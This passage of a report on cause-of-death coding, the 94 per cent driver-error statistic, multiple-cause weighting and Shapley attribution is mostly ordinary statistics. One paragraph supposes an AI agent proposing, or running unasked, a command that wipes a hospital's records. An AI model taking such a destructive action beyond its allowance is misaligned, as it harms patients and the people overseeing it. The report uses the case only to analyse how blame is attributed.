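The most likely reason for the ICD rule is to avoid undercounting HIV. The virus often kills by making people vulnerable to other infections, and if those deaths were counted under the other infections, the epidemic's toll would be split across many categories. But the rule also means that TB, a curable disease, isn't listed as the underlying cause of deaths that TB treatment might have prevented. Smith reports that 1.5 million people with HIV received preventive TB treatment in 2025. An official judging that programme by underlying-cause figures would have to look for its benefits under HIV.

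### COVID-19

*COVID-19 Mortality review in Malaysia and updates on clinical management of COVID-19* describes a WHO definition from January 2020 that counted anyone who died with a laboratory-confirmed infection as a COVID-19 death, whatever their symptoms. Malaysia was using that definition when it recorded its first COVID-19 death on 17 March.

A month later, WHO's *International Guidelines for Certification and Classification (Coding) of COVID-19* (2020) replaced the test with a judgement about illness. They defined a COVID-19 death as one resulting from a compatible illness in a probable or confirmed case, with no complete recovery between illness and death, unless there was a clear alternative cause that could not be related to COVID-19, such as an injury. The new definition no longer counted an infected person who died in a car crash, but it now counted someone who died of the typical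 illness without ever having had a test.

The priority rule is in the coding instructions, under which coders were to treat COVID-19 as not "due to, or as an obvious consequence of, anything else", as they already did with influenza. In an invented case, a patient with chronic lung disease catches COVID-19, develops pneumonia and dies. The doctor writes pneumonia on line (a), COVID-19 on line (b) and the lung disease in Part II. At SP6 the coder looks for an obvious cause of the COVID-19, but the instructions don't allow one, so the coder assigns the death to COVID-19 however much the lung disease contributed.

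In 1999, the coding rules began to accept more conditions as causes of pneumonia, which reduced the number of deaths assigned to it. For COVID-19, WHO accepted no other condition as a cause.

In one of WHO's worked examples, a doctor has written respiratory distress on line (a) of the death certificate, COVID-19 on line (b) and HIV on line (c), as though HIV had started the chain of causes. WHO tells the coder to select COVID-19 and says HIV belonged in Part II. If line (b) had been tuberculosis, the coder would have assigned the death to HIV.

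Deaths are not always assigned to COVID-19 when the certificate mentions it. In one WHO example, a heart attack leads to heart failure and COVID-19 is listed in Part II of the certificate. WHO assigns the death to the heart attack. A fatal car crash is likewise counted as a crash death even if the certificate mentions the virus. In another example, a woman dies of respiratory failure after "pregnancy complicated by COVID-19", and the underlying cause is a viral disease complicating pregnancy. The coder adds a second code to record the COVID-19.

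The doctor still had a great deal of influence, because coders would normally select COVID-19 as the cause of death if the doctor wrote it in Part I of the certificate, but might not if it appeared in Part II. WHO's safeguards tended to increase the count of COVID-19 deaths. WHO recommended manually checking certificates that mentioned the disease, especially those on which coders had selected another cause. Its list of phrases that coders could treat as synonyms for COVID-19 included "COVID-19 possible - tested negative".

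WHO explained in its guidelines that the primary goal was to identify all deaths due to COVID-19, and that the purpose of coding is to produce the most useful statistics. It told coders to follow the instructions "whether they can be considered medically correct or not", and told countries not to make their own corrections, which would have made their figures harder to compare.

### England's 28-day limit

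In the first months of the pandemic, England's daily count of COVID-19 deaths included everyone who had tested positive and later died, whatever the cause and however long afterwards. Public Health England, then the national public health agency, produced the count. In July 2020 the researchers Yoon Loke and Carl Heneghan pointed out that under this definition nobody who tested positive could be counted as recovered. A patient who left hospital in good health and was killed by a bus three months later would still be counted as a COVID-19 death.

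On 12 August the government limited the count to deaths within 28 days of a positive test and applied the limit to past deaths as well.

| | Total before | Total after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 42,072 | 36,695 | −5,377 (12.8%) |
| United Kingdom | 46,706 | 41,329 | −5,377 (11.5%) |

The agency recounted the same deaths, so the whole difference came from the definition. Some of the 5,377 deaths it removed could still have been due to COVID-19, since the new limit excluded people who died of the disease after six weeks on a ventilator. It also still counted someone who died in a crash ten days after a positive test. The agency therefore began a second series as well, which extended the limit to 60 days and added later deaths if COVID-19 was on the death certificate.

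The error in the original count also grew with time. In April 2020 few people had survived an infection long enough to die of something else, so a count with no time limit was a reasonable way to avoid missing deaths from an unfamiliar disease. By August there were many more survivors, and their deaths from other causes were adding to the daily figures. The 28-day limit showed the current trend better and gave the four nations of the UK a common measure.

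### The pregnancy checkbox

The ICD defines a maternal death as the death of a woman during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause related to the pregnancy or made worse by it. Deaths from accidents and unrelated illnesses do not count. Direct maternal deaths result from complications of pregnancy, such as severe bleeding, while indirect ones result from another illness that pregnancy aggravated, such as heart disease.

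Maternal deaths are rare, so small changes in coding can shift the total. Recorded US maternal deaths rose by 13 per cent between 1998 and 1999, when the country adopted ICD-10. Kusnoor and colleagues cite a study that attributed part of the rise to more indirect deaths being coded as maternal. After adjustment with the comparability ratio, the rise was not statistically significant.

A much larger change began in 2003, when the revised US standard death certificate added a checkbox to record whether a woman was pregnant when she died, had been pregnant within the previous 42 days, or had been pregnant between 43 days and a year before. The checkbox was meant to help coders recognise a maternal death when, for example, a doctor writes "heart failure" without mentioning that the patient gave birth three weeks earlier.

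The coding rule for the US pregnancy checkbox classified a death from natural causes as maternal if the box was ticked for pregnancy at death or within the previous 42 days, even if the doctor's description of the causes did not mention pregnancy. WHO's model certificate also includes a question about whether the pregnancy contributed to the death. The US box records only timing, so the rule in effect assumed that the pregnancy contributed.

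Even rare errors can distort the count of maternal deaths. In an invented example, 40,000 women of childbearing age die of natural causes in a year, and 400 of these are maternal deaths. If doctors wrongly tick the pregnancy box for 1 in 100 of the other 39,600, they add 396 false maternal deaths and almost double the count.

States adopted the pregnancy checkbox one at a time between 2003 and 2017, and some already had a pregnancy question with different wording. Each adoption could raise the national figure slightly, so the rule change looked like a steady rise instead of a single jump. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the part of the CDC that compiles death statistics, considered the mixed data unreliable and published no official national maternal mortality rate for 2008 to 2017.

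When NCHS resumed publication in January 2020, it also reported a form of dual coding. In *Evaluation of the Pregnancy Status Checkbox on the Identification of Maternal Deaths* (2020), Hoyert, Uddin and Miniño coded deaths from 2015 and 2016 with and without the pregnancy checkbox. Maternal mortality rates were 20.9 and 21.8 per 100,000 live births with the checkbox and 8.7 in both years without it, close to the 8.9 recorded in 2002. Starting with the 2018 data, NCHS stopped relying on the checkbox alone for women aged 45 and over, among whom false ticks were especially common. The official rate was 17.4 in 2018 and reached 32.9 in 2021, during the pandemic.

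### The dispute over the rise

Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *Maternal mortality in the United States*, counted a death as maternal only if the cause-of-death text mentioned pregnancy. They compared the results with those of the official method over two four-year periods.

| Maternal deaths per 100,000 live births | 1999–2002 | 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Official method | 9.65 | 23.6 |
| Pregnancy mentioned in the text | 10.2 | 10.4 |

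The maternal death rate more than doubled under the official method but hardly changed under the alternative. Joseph and colleagues found that the extra deaths counted by the official method often had causes with no obvious link to pregnancy. The rate of maternal deaths with cancer on the certificate rose more than fortyfold. Black women had much higher death rates than white women under both methods, so the disparity does not depend on the pregnancy checkbox.

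The CDC disagreed with the findings, saying the alternative method was known to miss a substantial number of maternal deaths. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called it irresponsible to reduce the country's maternal mortality crisis to overestimation.

The CDC's objection casts more doubt on the level of the alternative rates than on their trend. If doctors left pregnancy out of the text equally often in both periods, the rates would be too low in both, but the flat trend would still be right. The trend would be wrong if doctors stopped mentioning pregnancy in the text because they could now tick a box. That is plausible, and the certificates' text alone can't rule it out.

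MacDorman and colleagues (2016), in *Recent Increases in the U.S. Maternal Mortality Rate*, had treated the same break differently, raising the earlier figures to the level that the checkbox would probably have produced. For 48 states and Washington, DC, they estimated a rise from 18.8 in 2000 to 23.8 in 2014, about 27 per cent. They treated the checkbox as a better measure than the text, which Joseph and colleagues prefer. Both groups agree that much of the apparent rise came from the change in measurement.

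Baeva and colleagues (2018) tested the pregnancy box on death certificates against medical records in *Identifying Maternal Deaths in Texas Using an Enhanced Method, 2012*. The official data showed 147 maternal deaths in Texas in 2012. After matching death certificates to birth records and checking other files, they found 56. Data from one state in one unusual year cannot establish the national error rate, but they show that false ticks could outnumber the maternal deaths the box was meant to find.

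### Attention, laws and the case for the box

The rising figures drew attention from journalists and Congress. In 2017 ProPublica and NPR ran *Lost Mothers*, an investigation of maternal deaths in the United States. The Preventing Maternal Deaths Act, which became law in December 2018, provided federal support for state committees that review individual deaths. In 2021 Congress let states extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, from 60 days after a birth to a full year, and in 2022 made the option permanent.

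The checkbox may have contributed to this, but we can't tell how much from the sequence of events. Campaigners could also point to the gap in death rates between Black and white women, the lower rates in other rich countries, and cases of women whose deaths better care could have prevented. None of these arguments depended on a rising national rate, and the 2018 law passed when NCHS was not publishing a national rate.

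The box was added because studies before 2003 that linked death certificates to birth records had repeatedly found maternal deaths missing from the official figures. A missed death is also harder to correct later than one counted by mistake. A review committee can read the records and exclude a woman who was never pregnant, but it may never learn of a mother whose certificate mentions only heart failure. However, the official national rate is calculated from the certificates without waiting for the committees to finish.

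## The claim that drivers cause 94 per cent of road crashes

Coders of death certificates try to trace each death back to the condition that started it. In 2005, US crash investigators began a large survey that instead recorded the last thing to go wrong before each crash. They assigned that failure to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes. Officials and advocates of automated driving then repeated the figure for years as the share of crashes that drivers cause, although the agency behind the survey had warned against reading it that way.

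### How investigators chose a "critical reason"

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, ran the survey at the request of Congress and described its methods in *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008). Investigators monitored police and ambulance radio to reach crashes before the police cleared them. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, inspected the vehicles and the road, and collected at least 600 items of information on each crash. The national estimates come from 5,471 crashes between July 2005 and December 2007, weighted to represent about 2.19 million.

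A crash qualified only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, emergency medical services were dispatched, and at least one of the first three vehicles involved was a light passenger vehicle that needed towing. Few of these crashes were fatal. Only 0.8 per cent of the drivers died, and almost half were unhurt.

The survey treated a crash as a simple chain of events. Investigators first identified the critical pre-crash event, such as a car drifting over a lane line, that made the collision unavoidable. They then chose a critical reason, defined as the immediate reason for that event and "often the last failure in the causal chain". They normally chose one per crash and assigned it to a driver, a vehicle or the environment. They could also list any number of associated factors, such as a wet road or a tired driver, but did not judge whether these had contributed to the crash.

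NHTSA published the totals seven years later in *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015).

| Critical reason assigned to | Estimated crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 2,046,000 | 94% |
| Vehicle | 44,000 | 2% |
| Environment (road, weather, glare) | 52,000 | 2% |
| Unknown | 47,000 | 2% |

The same two-page summary has a warning in italics that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". NHTSA had given similar warnings in the 2008 report.

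### One crash with three causes

In an invented crash, a driver doing 65 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone comes round a bend and sees a van 45 metres ahead, waiting to turn at a junction with no turning lane. The car has worn brakes and needs 54 metres to stop, so it hits the van. It would have stopped in 35 metres at the speed limit, or in 41 metres at 65 with good brakes. A turning lane would have kept the van out of the way. The speeding, the brakes and the junction are therefore each a but-for cause of the crash.

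An investigator using the survey's method would probably choose "too fast for conditions" as the critical reason. The junction had been there for years and the brakes had worn down over months, so the driver's speed was the last failure. A hundred crashes like this would be counted as 100 for drivers and none for vehicles or roads, even though new brakes or a turning lane would have prevented every one. The brakes might not even appear among the associated factors, because investigators did not inspect vehicles in detail and relied mostly on what they could see from outside.

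One of NHTSA's real examples is similar. A woman in a pickup truck tried to overtake a minivan in the rain, on a highway that curved and narrowed from four lanes to three. Her rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left (less than a millimetre). She felt the back of the truck slip, lost control, and hit a concrete barrier and then the minivan. NHTSA included the case to illustrate a vehicle deficiency, but the critical reason it assigned was a driver error, going too fast for heavy rain.

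Investigators following the survey's rule didn't always assign the critical reason to the driver. In another example, a woman drove through a stop sign that leaves and branches had completely covered. Investigators assigned the critical reason to the sign, although they noted that she was inattentive and did not know the road. NHTSA acknowledged that the choice could be subjective. If the branches had covered only half the sign, another investigator might well have decided that she failed to look.

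The associated factors give some idea of what the single label left out. About 192,000 vehicles had a tyre or wheel deficiency, but tyres or wheels were the critical reason in only about 19,000 crashes. About 633,000 vehicles had at least one road-related factor, usually a wet or slick surface. Investigators recorded these factors for at most three vehicles per crash, so at least 211,000 crashes involved one, or nearly 10 per cent of the total. The road was the critical reason in fewer than 2 per cent. Some of these factors will have made no difference, for example when a driver fell asleep on a wet road and would have crashed on a dry one too.

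### How a last failure became a cause

The belief that drivers cause about nine in ten crashes is older than the survey. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, traces it partly to a 1979 study in which driver error contributed to 92.6 per cent of accidents. Smith (2013) qualified the claim in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, writing that human error causes some 90 per cent of crashes "at least in part". He thought this was a good starting point for discussing automated vehicles but a poor conclusion, partly because automation shifts some of the error from drivers to designers.

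NHTSA's leaders were less careful. In July 2016 the agency's administrator cited two numbers at a conference on automated vehicles to explain why the agency was so "forward-leaning" on the technology. According to NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016), the first was the 35,200 deaths on American roads the year before, and the second was the 94 per cent of crashes that the administrator attributed to a human choice or error. The administrator added that accounting for all those choices could potentially prevent or mitigate 19 of every 20 crashes, which treated a count of last failures as an estimate of what a new technology might prevent.

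Later versions of the claim referred to more serious crashes. NHTSA's 2017 guidance on automated driving, *A Vision for Safety*, described human error as the major factor in 94 per cent of "all fatal crashes", though the survey was not a sample of fatal crashes. By December 2018, NHTSA's web page *Automated Vehicles for Safety* had the version that became famous: "94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error".

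By then, others were also using the figure. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) lists the transport secretary Elaine Chao, the national association of state highway officials and an Ohio agency that used it to justify autonomous vehicles. Iowa's director of traffic and safety defended the figure to Streetsblog USA as a way of generalising from the study to the "best estimated cause" of the country's crashes. A Maine resident cited the NHTSA percentages to state legislators as evidence against compulsory vehicle inspections, but the survey was a poor source for that argument because its investigators had not inspected the vehicles in detail.

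The 2016 speech is good evidence that officials gave the figure as a reason for backing automated driving. They might have backed it just as strongly without the figure, because 35,200 deaths a year was a strong reason on its own.

### The safety board objects

Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport disasters. In January 2022 she told the Associated Press that the statistic was misleading and that NHTSA's continued use of it was "dangerous". Transport Topics ran the story as *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, in which she argued that the number "relieves everybody else of responsibility" for safety, including the Department of Transportation. In Streetsblog USA's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), she said those others included planners, designers, engineers and regulators. She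 also complained that once the figure was on NHTSA's page about automated vehicles, people promoting them used it to say that their cars would fix the problem.

NHTSA promised to change the wording and, according to Streetsblog USA, removed the figure within days. Later that month the department published its first National Roadway Safety Strategy. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *USDOT's National Roadway Safety Strategy for Making Vehicles, Drivers, and Roadways Safer* (2022), quotes the new wording, which calls human behaviour "a contributing factor" in most crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. This is an any-mention claim, so the road and the vehicle could also have contributed to the same crash.

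The strategy also adopted the Safe System Approach, which is to design roads, vehicles and speeds so that people's inevitable mistakes do not kill anyone. Homendy called it a "bold paradigm shift" in a statement from the NTSB (2022). By July 2026, NHTSA's page on automated vehicles endorsed the approach and no longer gave the 94 per cent figure.

The older claim that human error causes most crashes has outlasted the 94 per cent figure. At a Senate hearing on self-driving cars in February 2026, Senator Ted Cruz attributed the vast majority of crashes to human error, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz* records. Three months later, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Congress' belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries* (2026) argued for a national law on self-driving cars on the grounds that human error causes over 90 per cent of collisions.

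### Involvement and prevention

Drivers are involved in most crashes. The National Academies describe detailed crash data in which more than 95 per cent of cases involved human factors or a human error. Zukowski (2021) reported in *To Cut Traffic Deaths* that, before the 2022 strategy came out, the association of state highway safety offices urged the department to keep driver behaviour in it. Investigators did assign 94 per cent of critical reasons to drivers, so critics such as Vice, which called the statistic "made up", overstate their case. Counting every contributing cause in the same crashes would mainly raise the figures for roads and vehicles, and would lower the drivers' figure little, if at all.

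Hauer (2020) argues in *Crash causation and prevention* that counting causes directs people to possible remedies and helps them judge which are promising. The 94 per cent figure directs them to the driver, but the best remedy for a driver's mistake may be a change to the car or the road. Automatic emergency braking, for example, brakes the car even when the driver has looked away, and Cantwell (2026), in *Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement*, told the Senate hearing that it reduces injuries from rear collisions by 60 per cent.

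Many remedies save lives without preventing the crash. A seat belt, for example, does not affect the critical reason for a crash. The NHTSA administrator who used the 94 per cent figure in a 2016 speech ended it with an estimate that vehicle safety technologies, including seat belts and air bags, had saved 613,501 lives in 50 years. That effect could not be predicted from a table that assigns the critical reason to vehicles in 2 per cent of crashes.

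To choose between remedies, an official needs to know how many deaths each one could affect and what fraction of those it would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 940 of 1,000 road deaths have a driver error as the critical reason. A publicity campaign that prevented 2 per cent of those would save about 19 lives. If 300 of the 1,000 people died when their car left the road, and roadside barriers would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the barriers would save 30. Most of those 300 deaths would also have a driver error as the critical reason.

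Even for automated cars, which replace the driver, the figure is a poor guide to how many crashes would be prevented. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) re-examines the survey's data and sorts the crashes by all the driver-related factors that contributed. Only 23 per cent involved failures of perception alone, and another 10 per cent involved a drunk or otherwise incapacitated driver. If automated cars saw better than people and never became incapacitated, but otherwise made the same errors, the other 67 per cent of crashes could remain. Many of these involved speeding or illegal manoeuvres, which a car's designers could rule out or allow, so the share that would actually remain depends partly on design.

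A direct comparison of crash rates avoids the question of cause. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They had to judge from written descriptions which incidents someone would have reported to the police, and the result covers crashes, not deaths. The comparison is still much better evidence for automated driving than the 94 per cent figure. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40 per cent less often. Investigators would usually assign the second kind of crash to the driver behind, so a table of critical reasons would not show that changing the car in front could help.

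### When the last human act follows a machine's

In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stopped vehicles in Texas and Pennsylvania and killed three people. Both crashes involved BlueCruise, a Ford system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Ford and other carmakers stress that such systems do not replace the driver (Spotlight PA, 2026). Under a last-event rule, an investigator could assign both crashes to drivers who failed to brake. In March 2026, the NTSB found that overreliance on the automation had contributed to both crashes. It also identified gaps in federal oversight, such as the lack of a requirement for these systems to record crash data.

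Other AI failures could be classified the same way, though this is an inference from road crashes and not a measured result. Suppose an AI agent proposes a command that would wipe a hospital's records, and a tired employee approves it without reading it. Under a rule that attributes failures to the last human act, this would count as operator error, even if the developer had rushed the agent's testing. If the employee had approved the command out of malice, it would count as misuse. The comparison works only when a person acts near the end of the chain of events. If the agent can run the command without asking anyone, the last human act may be the decision to install the agent, months earlier.

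## Counting every cause on a death certificate

French death certificates for 2010 listed an average of 3.4 causes, as did Australian ones for 2017. Statisticians have devised several ways to count all of the causes, not just the underlying one. These methods don't need a rule for selecting a single cause, but they all need a rule for how much weight to give each cause.

### Five ways to count one death

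*Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death* (Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a death certificate. The doctor has written pneumonia on line (a) of Part I, chronic respiratory failure on line (b) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, on line (c). Part II lists diabetes and dementia. Coders select COPD as the underlying cause.

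An any-mention count credits the whole death to each of the five conditions. The other methods divide it, so that the weights for one death always add up to 1. If the certificate has n conditions, m of them in Part II, and the analyst chooses a weight p for the underlying cause, the formulas are:

- Equal weights: 1/n for every condition.
- Fixed weight, rest to all: p for the underlying cause and (1 − p)/(n − 1) for each other condition.
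- Fixed weight, rest to Part II: p for the underlying cause, (1 − p)/m for each condition in Part II, and nothing for the other conditions in Part I.

If there is no other condition to share with, the underlying cause keeps the whole death. With p set to 0.5, the example comes out like this:

| Condition | Underlying cause only | Any mention | Equal weights | Half, rest to all | Half, rest to Part II |
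|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Chronic respiratory failure | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| COPD | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Dementia | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last method leaves out pneumonia and respiratory failure because they are consequences of the COPD.

Another measure needs many certificates instead of one. It is the ratio

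any-mention death rate / underlying-cause death rate.

A ratio of 1 means coders select the condition every time it appears on a certificate, and a ratio of 2 means they select it half the time.

Any-mention counts can help check whether a trend is real. *A new data driven method for summarising multiple cause of death data* (Dobson, McElwee and colleagues, 2023) describes how dementia rose from fourth to second among Australia's underlying causes of death between 2006 and 2013. Its rate as an underlying cause grew by about 1 per cent a year, but its rate elsewhere on the certificate fell by about as much, so the any-mention rate stayed level. Much of the apparent rise therefore probably came from changes in certification and coding.

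### France in 2010

Piffaretti and colleagues applied the three weighting methods to all 552,571 deaths in France in 2010. They compared the resulting death rates, adjusted for age and sex, with the usual rates for underlying causes.

| Cause | Equal weights | Half, rest to all | Half, rest to Part II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases | +69% | +44% | +42% |
| Mental disorders | +2% | 0% | +34% |
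| Endocrine and nutritional diseases | +3% | +6% | +33% |
| of which diabetes | −25% | −9% | +30% |
| Blood diseases | +60% | +40% | +26% |
| Genitourinary diseases | +26% | +15% | +24% |
| Cancers and other tumours | −36% | −26% | −7% |
| Accidents, violence and other external causes | −40% | −31% | −13% |
| Pneumonia | +10% | +5% | −13% |

Piffaretti and colleagues trust the last column most, where five broad groups rise by more than 20 per cent. The percentages can mislead because the groups differ greatly in size. The 42 per cent rise for skin diseases is only about 1 death per 100,000 people, while the 7 per cent fall for cancers is about 20 per 100,000.

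The first and last columns lead to opposite conclusions about whether the official tables understate diabetes. When diabetes is the underlying cause, equal weighting assigns most of the death to the complications the doctor listed above it in Part I, while the Part II method assigns them nothing. The estimate for pneumonia, which is often itself a complication, shifts in the opposite direction.

Equal weighting also counts vague entries as much as specific diseases, which raised the rate for symptoms and ill-defined causes by 253 per cent. Piffaretti and colleagues suggest giving vague entries less weight. They accept that their weights are subjective, but point out that giving the underlying cause a weight of 1 is subjective too.

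### Australia from 2006 to 2017

In *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes*, Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,773,399 deaths into 136 groups of conditions. For deaths in 2015–17, they also calculated weighted rates that assigned half of each death to the underlying cause and the rest to Part II of the death certificate.

| Condition | Ratio of any-mention to underlying-cause rate | Change in rate after weighting | Rank by underlying cause | Rank by any mention | Rank after weighting |
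|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 35.5 | +482% | Below 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Renal failure | 8.7 | +82% | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 6.5 | +57% | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Diabetes | 3.5 | +30% | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 1.9 | −13% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lung cancer | 1.1 | −17% | 4 | 12 | 5 |

Hypertension, or high blood pressure, appeared on 60,298 certificates in those three years, about one in eight. Its ratio of 35.5 means coders selected it as the underlying cause on only about 3 per cent of the certificates that listed it. The best argument for publishing a second table is that a health official who saw only the underlying-cause table would not find hypertension among the top 20 causes, even though drugs can treat it.

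Such a table can understate a cause's importance, as it does with suicide. Suicide was the underlying cause of 9,132 deaths, but weighting reduced that to 5,850 and moved it from 9th place to 19th. If the doctor or coroner lists any other condition in Part II, the weighting assigns half of the death to that condition. Yet without the suicides, none of the 9,132 people would have died when they did.

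The results also depend on details that are easy to miss. Bishop and colleagues used the same weights as the French study, but the rate for mental disorders rose by 139 per cent in Australia and 34 per cent in France. For musculoskeletal diseases, the figures were 75 and 11 per cent. Bishop and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to the list of causes and the handling of vague or repeated entries, as well as to national differences in coding and certification.

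One of their examples shows how the list's grouping of causes affects their shares. The underlying cause is lung cancer, and Part II contains emphysema and two forms of ischaemic heart disease. Because the list puts both forms in one group, heart disease and emphysema each get a quarter of the death. If the list had a separate group for each form, the three entries would each get a sixth, and heart disease would get a third in total.

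Bishop and colleagues say that "all known weighting methods are arbitrary", but they think half is a reasonable weight for the underlying cause, which countries identify by agreed rules. *Multiple cause of death during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of Colombia and Brazil, uses the same weight to give priority to the underlying condition. Half is a convenient convention, and nobody has measured whether underlying causes contribute that much to deaths.

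### Weights from the data

Dobson and colleagues tried to avoid choosing p. Their method gives a contributing condition more weight if it often accompanies the underlying cause on other certificates. For underlying cause u and contributing condition c, they first calculate

x = deaths with underlying cause u that also list c / all deaths with underlying cause u.

On a certificate with n contributing conditions, c gets x/n, and the underlying cause keeps whatever is left.

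Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of certificates with heart disease as the underlying cause also list diabetes, and 2 per cent list lung cancer. If one of these certificates lists diabetes but not lung cancer, diabetes gets 0.2 of the death and heart disease 0.8. If it lists both, diabetes gets 0.1, lung cancer 0.01 and heart disease 0.89.

Dobson and colleagues applied the method to 1,663,234 deaths of Australians aged 60 or over between 2006 and 2018. The shares for three causes rose: hypertensive disease from 1.13 to 2.05 per cent, diabetes from 2.58 to 2.74 and dementia from 8.15 to 8.44. The share for ischaemic heart disease fell from 14.98 to 14.37 per cent. Deaths attributed to lung cancer fell by about 4 per cent, much less than the 17 per cent in Bishop and colleagues' table, although the two studies used different age groups and lists. Dobson and colleagues consider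 the small reduction an advantage of the method, because they see no good public health reason to move cancer deaths to other headings.

The order of the leading causes hardly changed, which Dobson and colleagues take as confirmation that the usual tables are sound. This is weak evidence, because the formula assigns most of each death to the underlying cause unless the other conditions very often accompany it. The formula also treats frequency as a sign of causation, although a condition that is common in old age will appear on many heart disease certificates whether or not it harms the heart.

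Their own example with ten invented deaths gives an odd result for the same reason. Both deaths with underlying cause D also list B and C. On the certificate that lists only those three, B and C therefore get half the death each and D gets nothing, even though D is the underlying cause. Real data would rarely produce a result this extreme, but choosing this formula is as much a judgement as choosing p.

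No formula can give weight to a condition that the doctor left off the certificate. Dobson and colleagues cite evidence that certificates mention diabetes or dementia for only 40 to 50 per cent of the people known to have had them. *Quantifying years of life lost in Australia* also mentions that general practitioners and specialists differ in how they certify deaths. The average number of causes on Australian coroners' certificates rose from 2.7 to 3.8 between 2006 and 2017, which Bishop and colleagues attribute partly to better data becoming available.

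More thorough certificates change the totals under every method in this section. A half-weight table counts one COPD death if a doctor lists COPD alone, but only half a death if the doctor adds diabetes in Part II. A trend towards fuller certificates could therefore look like progress against COPD.

### Why attributable fractions can exceed 100 per cent

Weighting makes the shares add up to 100 per cent. Attributable fractions can add up to more, as the figures for oesophageal cancer showed, and Rothman's sufficient-cause model explains why.

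Rothman and Greenland give these invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people a year:

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

If the differences are causal, people who both smoke and drink would have a rate of 3 instead of 12 if they had never smoked, so 75 per cent of their cases are attributable to smoking. If they had never drunk, their rate would be 4, so 67 per cent are attributable to alcohol. The two fractions add up to 142 per cent because both include the cases that needed both exposures.

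The total grows with each additional cause a case needs. *The causal pie model* repeats Rothman's example of a lamp that needs a bulb, wiring, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. The lamp won't light if any one of these is missing, so each accounts for 100 per cent of the light and the five together account for 500 per cent.

People who expect the percentages for different causes to add up to 100 can reach false conclusions by subtraction. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that work exposures caused up to 40 per cent of cancers. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and said much less than 40 per cent was left. Rothman and Greenland reject that argument, whatever the true figure for work exposures, because a cancer can be due to both smoking and asbestos at work. Krieger (2017) makes a similar objection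 to the US website County Health Rankings, whose model of health assigns 30 per cent to behaviour, 20 to clinical care, 40 to social and economic factors and 10 to the physical environment. It would be the same mistake to argue that misalignment can account for at most 45 per cent of AI risk because misuse accounts for 55.

Large fractions can also come from broad definitions. Levine points out that anyone who treated being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer could report an attributable fraction of 100 per cent without learning anything about the disease.

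### Averaging over every order

Attributable fractions add up without double counting if the analyst removes the causes one at a time and credits each with only the additional cases prevented. Epidemiologists call these sequential attributable fractions. If every cause listed for the 100 invented catastrophes at the start of the report was necessary, removing structural causes first prevents 60 catastrophes, removing misalignment next prevents another 25, and removing misuse prevents the last 15. In the opposite order, misuse is credited with 55, misalignment with 35 and structural causes with 10.

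Two of the six precedence rankings gave these same figures. Choosing which cause to remove first has the same effect on the shares as choosing which to rank first.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players, avoids the choice by averaging over every order. Let v(S) be the number of catastrophes that someone would prevent by removing all the causes in a set S, and let k be the total number of causes. In the form that *The Shapley value for a fair division of group discounts* sets out, the share of cause i is

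Σ [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of causes in it. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the causes in S come before i. The second is what removing i adds at that point.

With three causes there are six orders, so the calculation is short:

- Misalignment: (25 + 20 + 55 + 55 + 20 + 35) / 6 = 35
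- Misuse: (15 + 20 + 15 + 35 + 55 + 55) / 6 = 32.5
- Structure: (60 + 60 + 30 + 10 + 25 + 10) / 6 = 32.5

A quicker way to get these numbers is to split each catastrophe equally among its causes. Misalignment gets all of the 20 cases it causes alone, half of the 15 it shares with structure, half of the 5 it shares with misuse and a third of the 15 with all three causes, for a total of 20 + 7.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 35. Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2021), in *Mathematical indices for the influence of risk factors on the lethality*, prove that equal splitting always gives the Shapley value for data of this kind. Weighting the conditions on a death certificate equally therefore gives the same result as averaging over every possible ranking of them.

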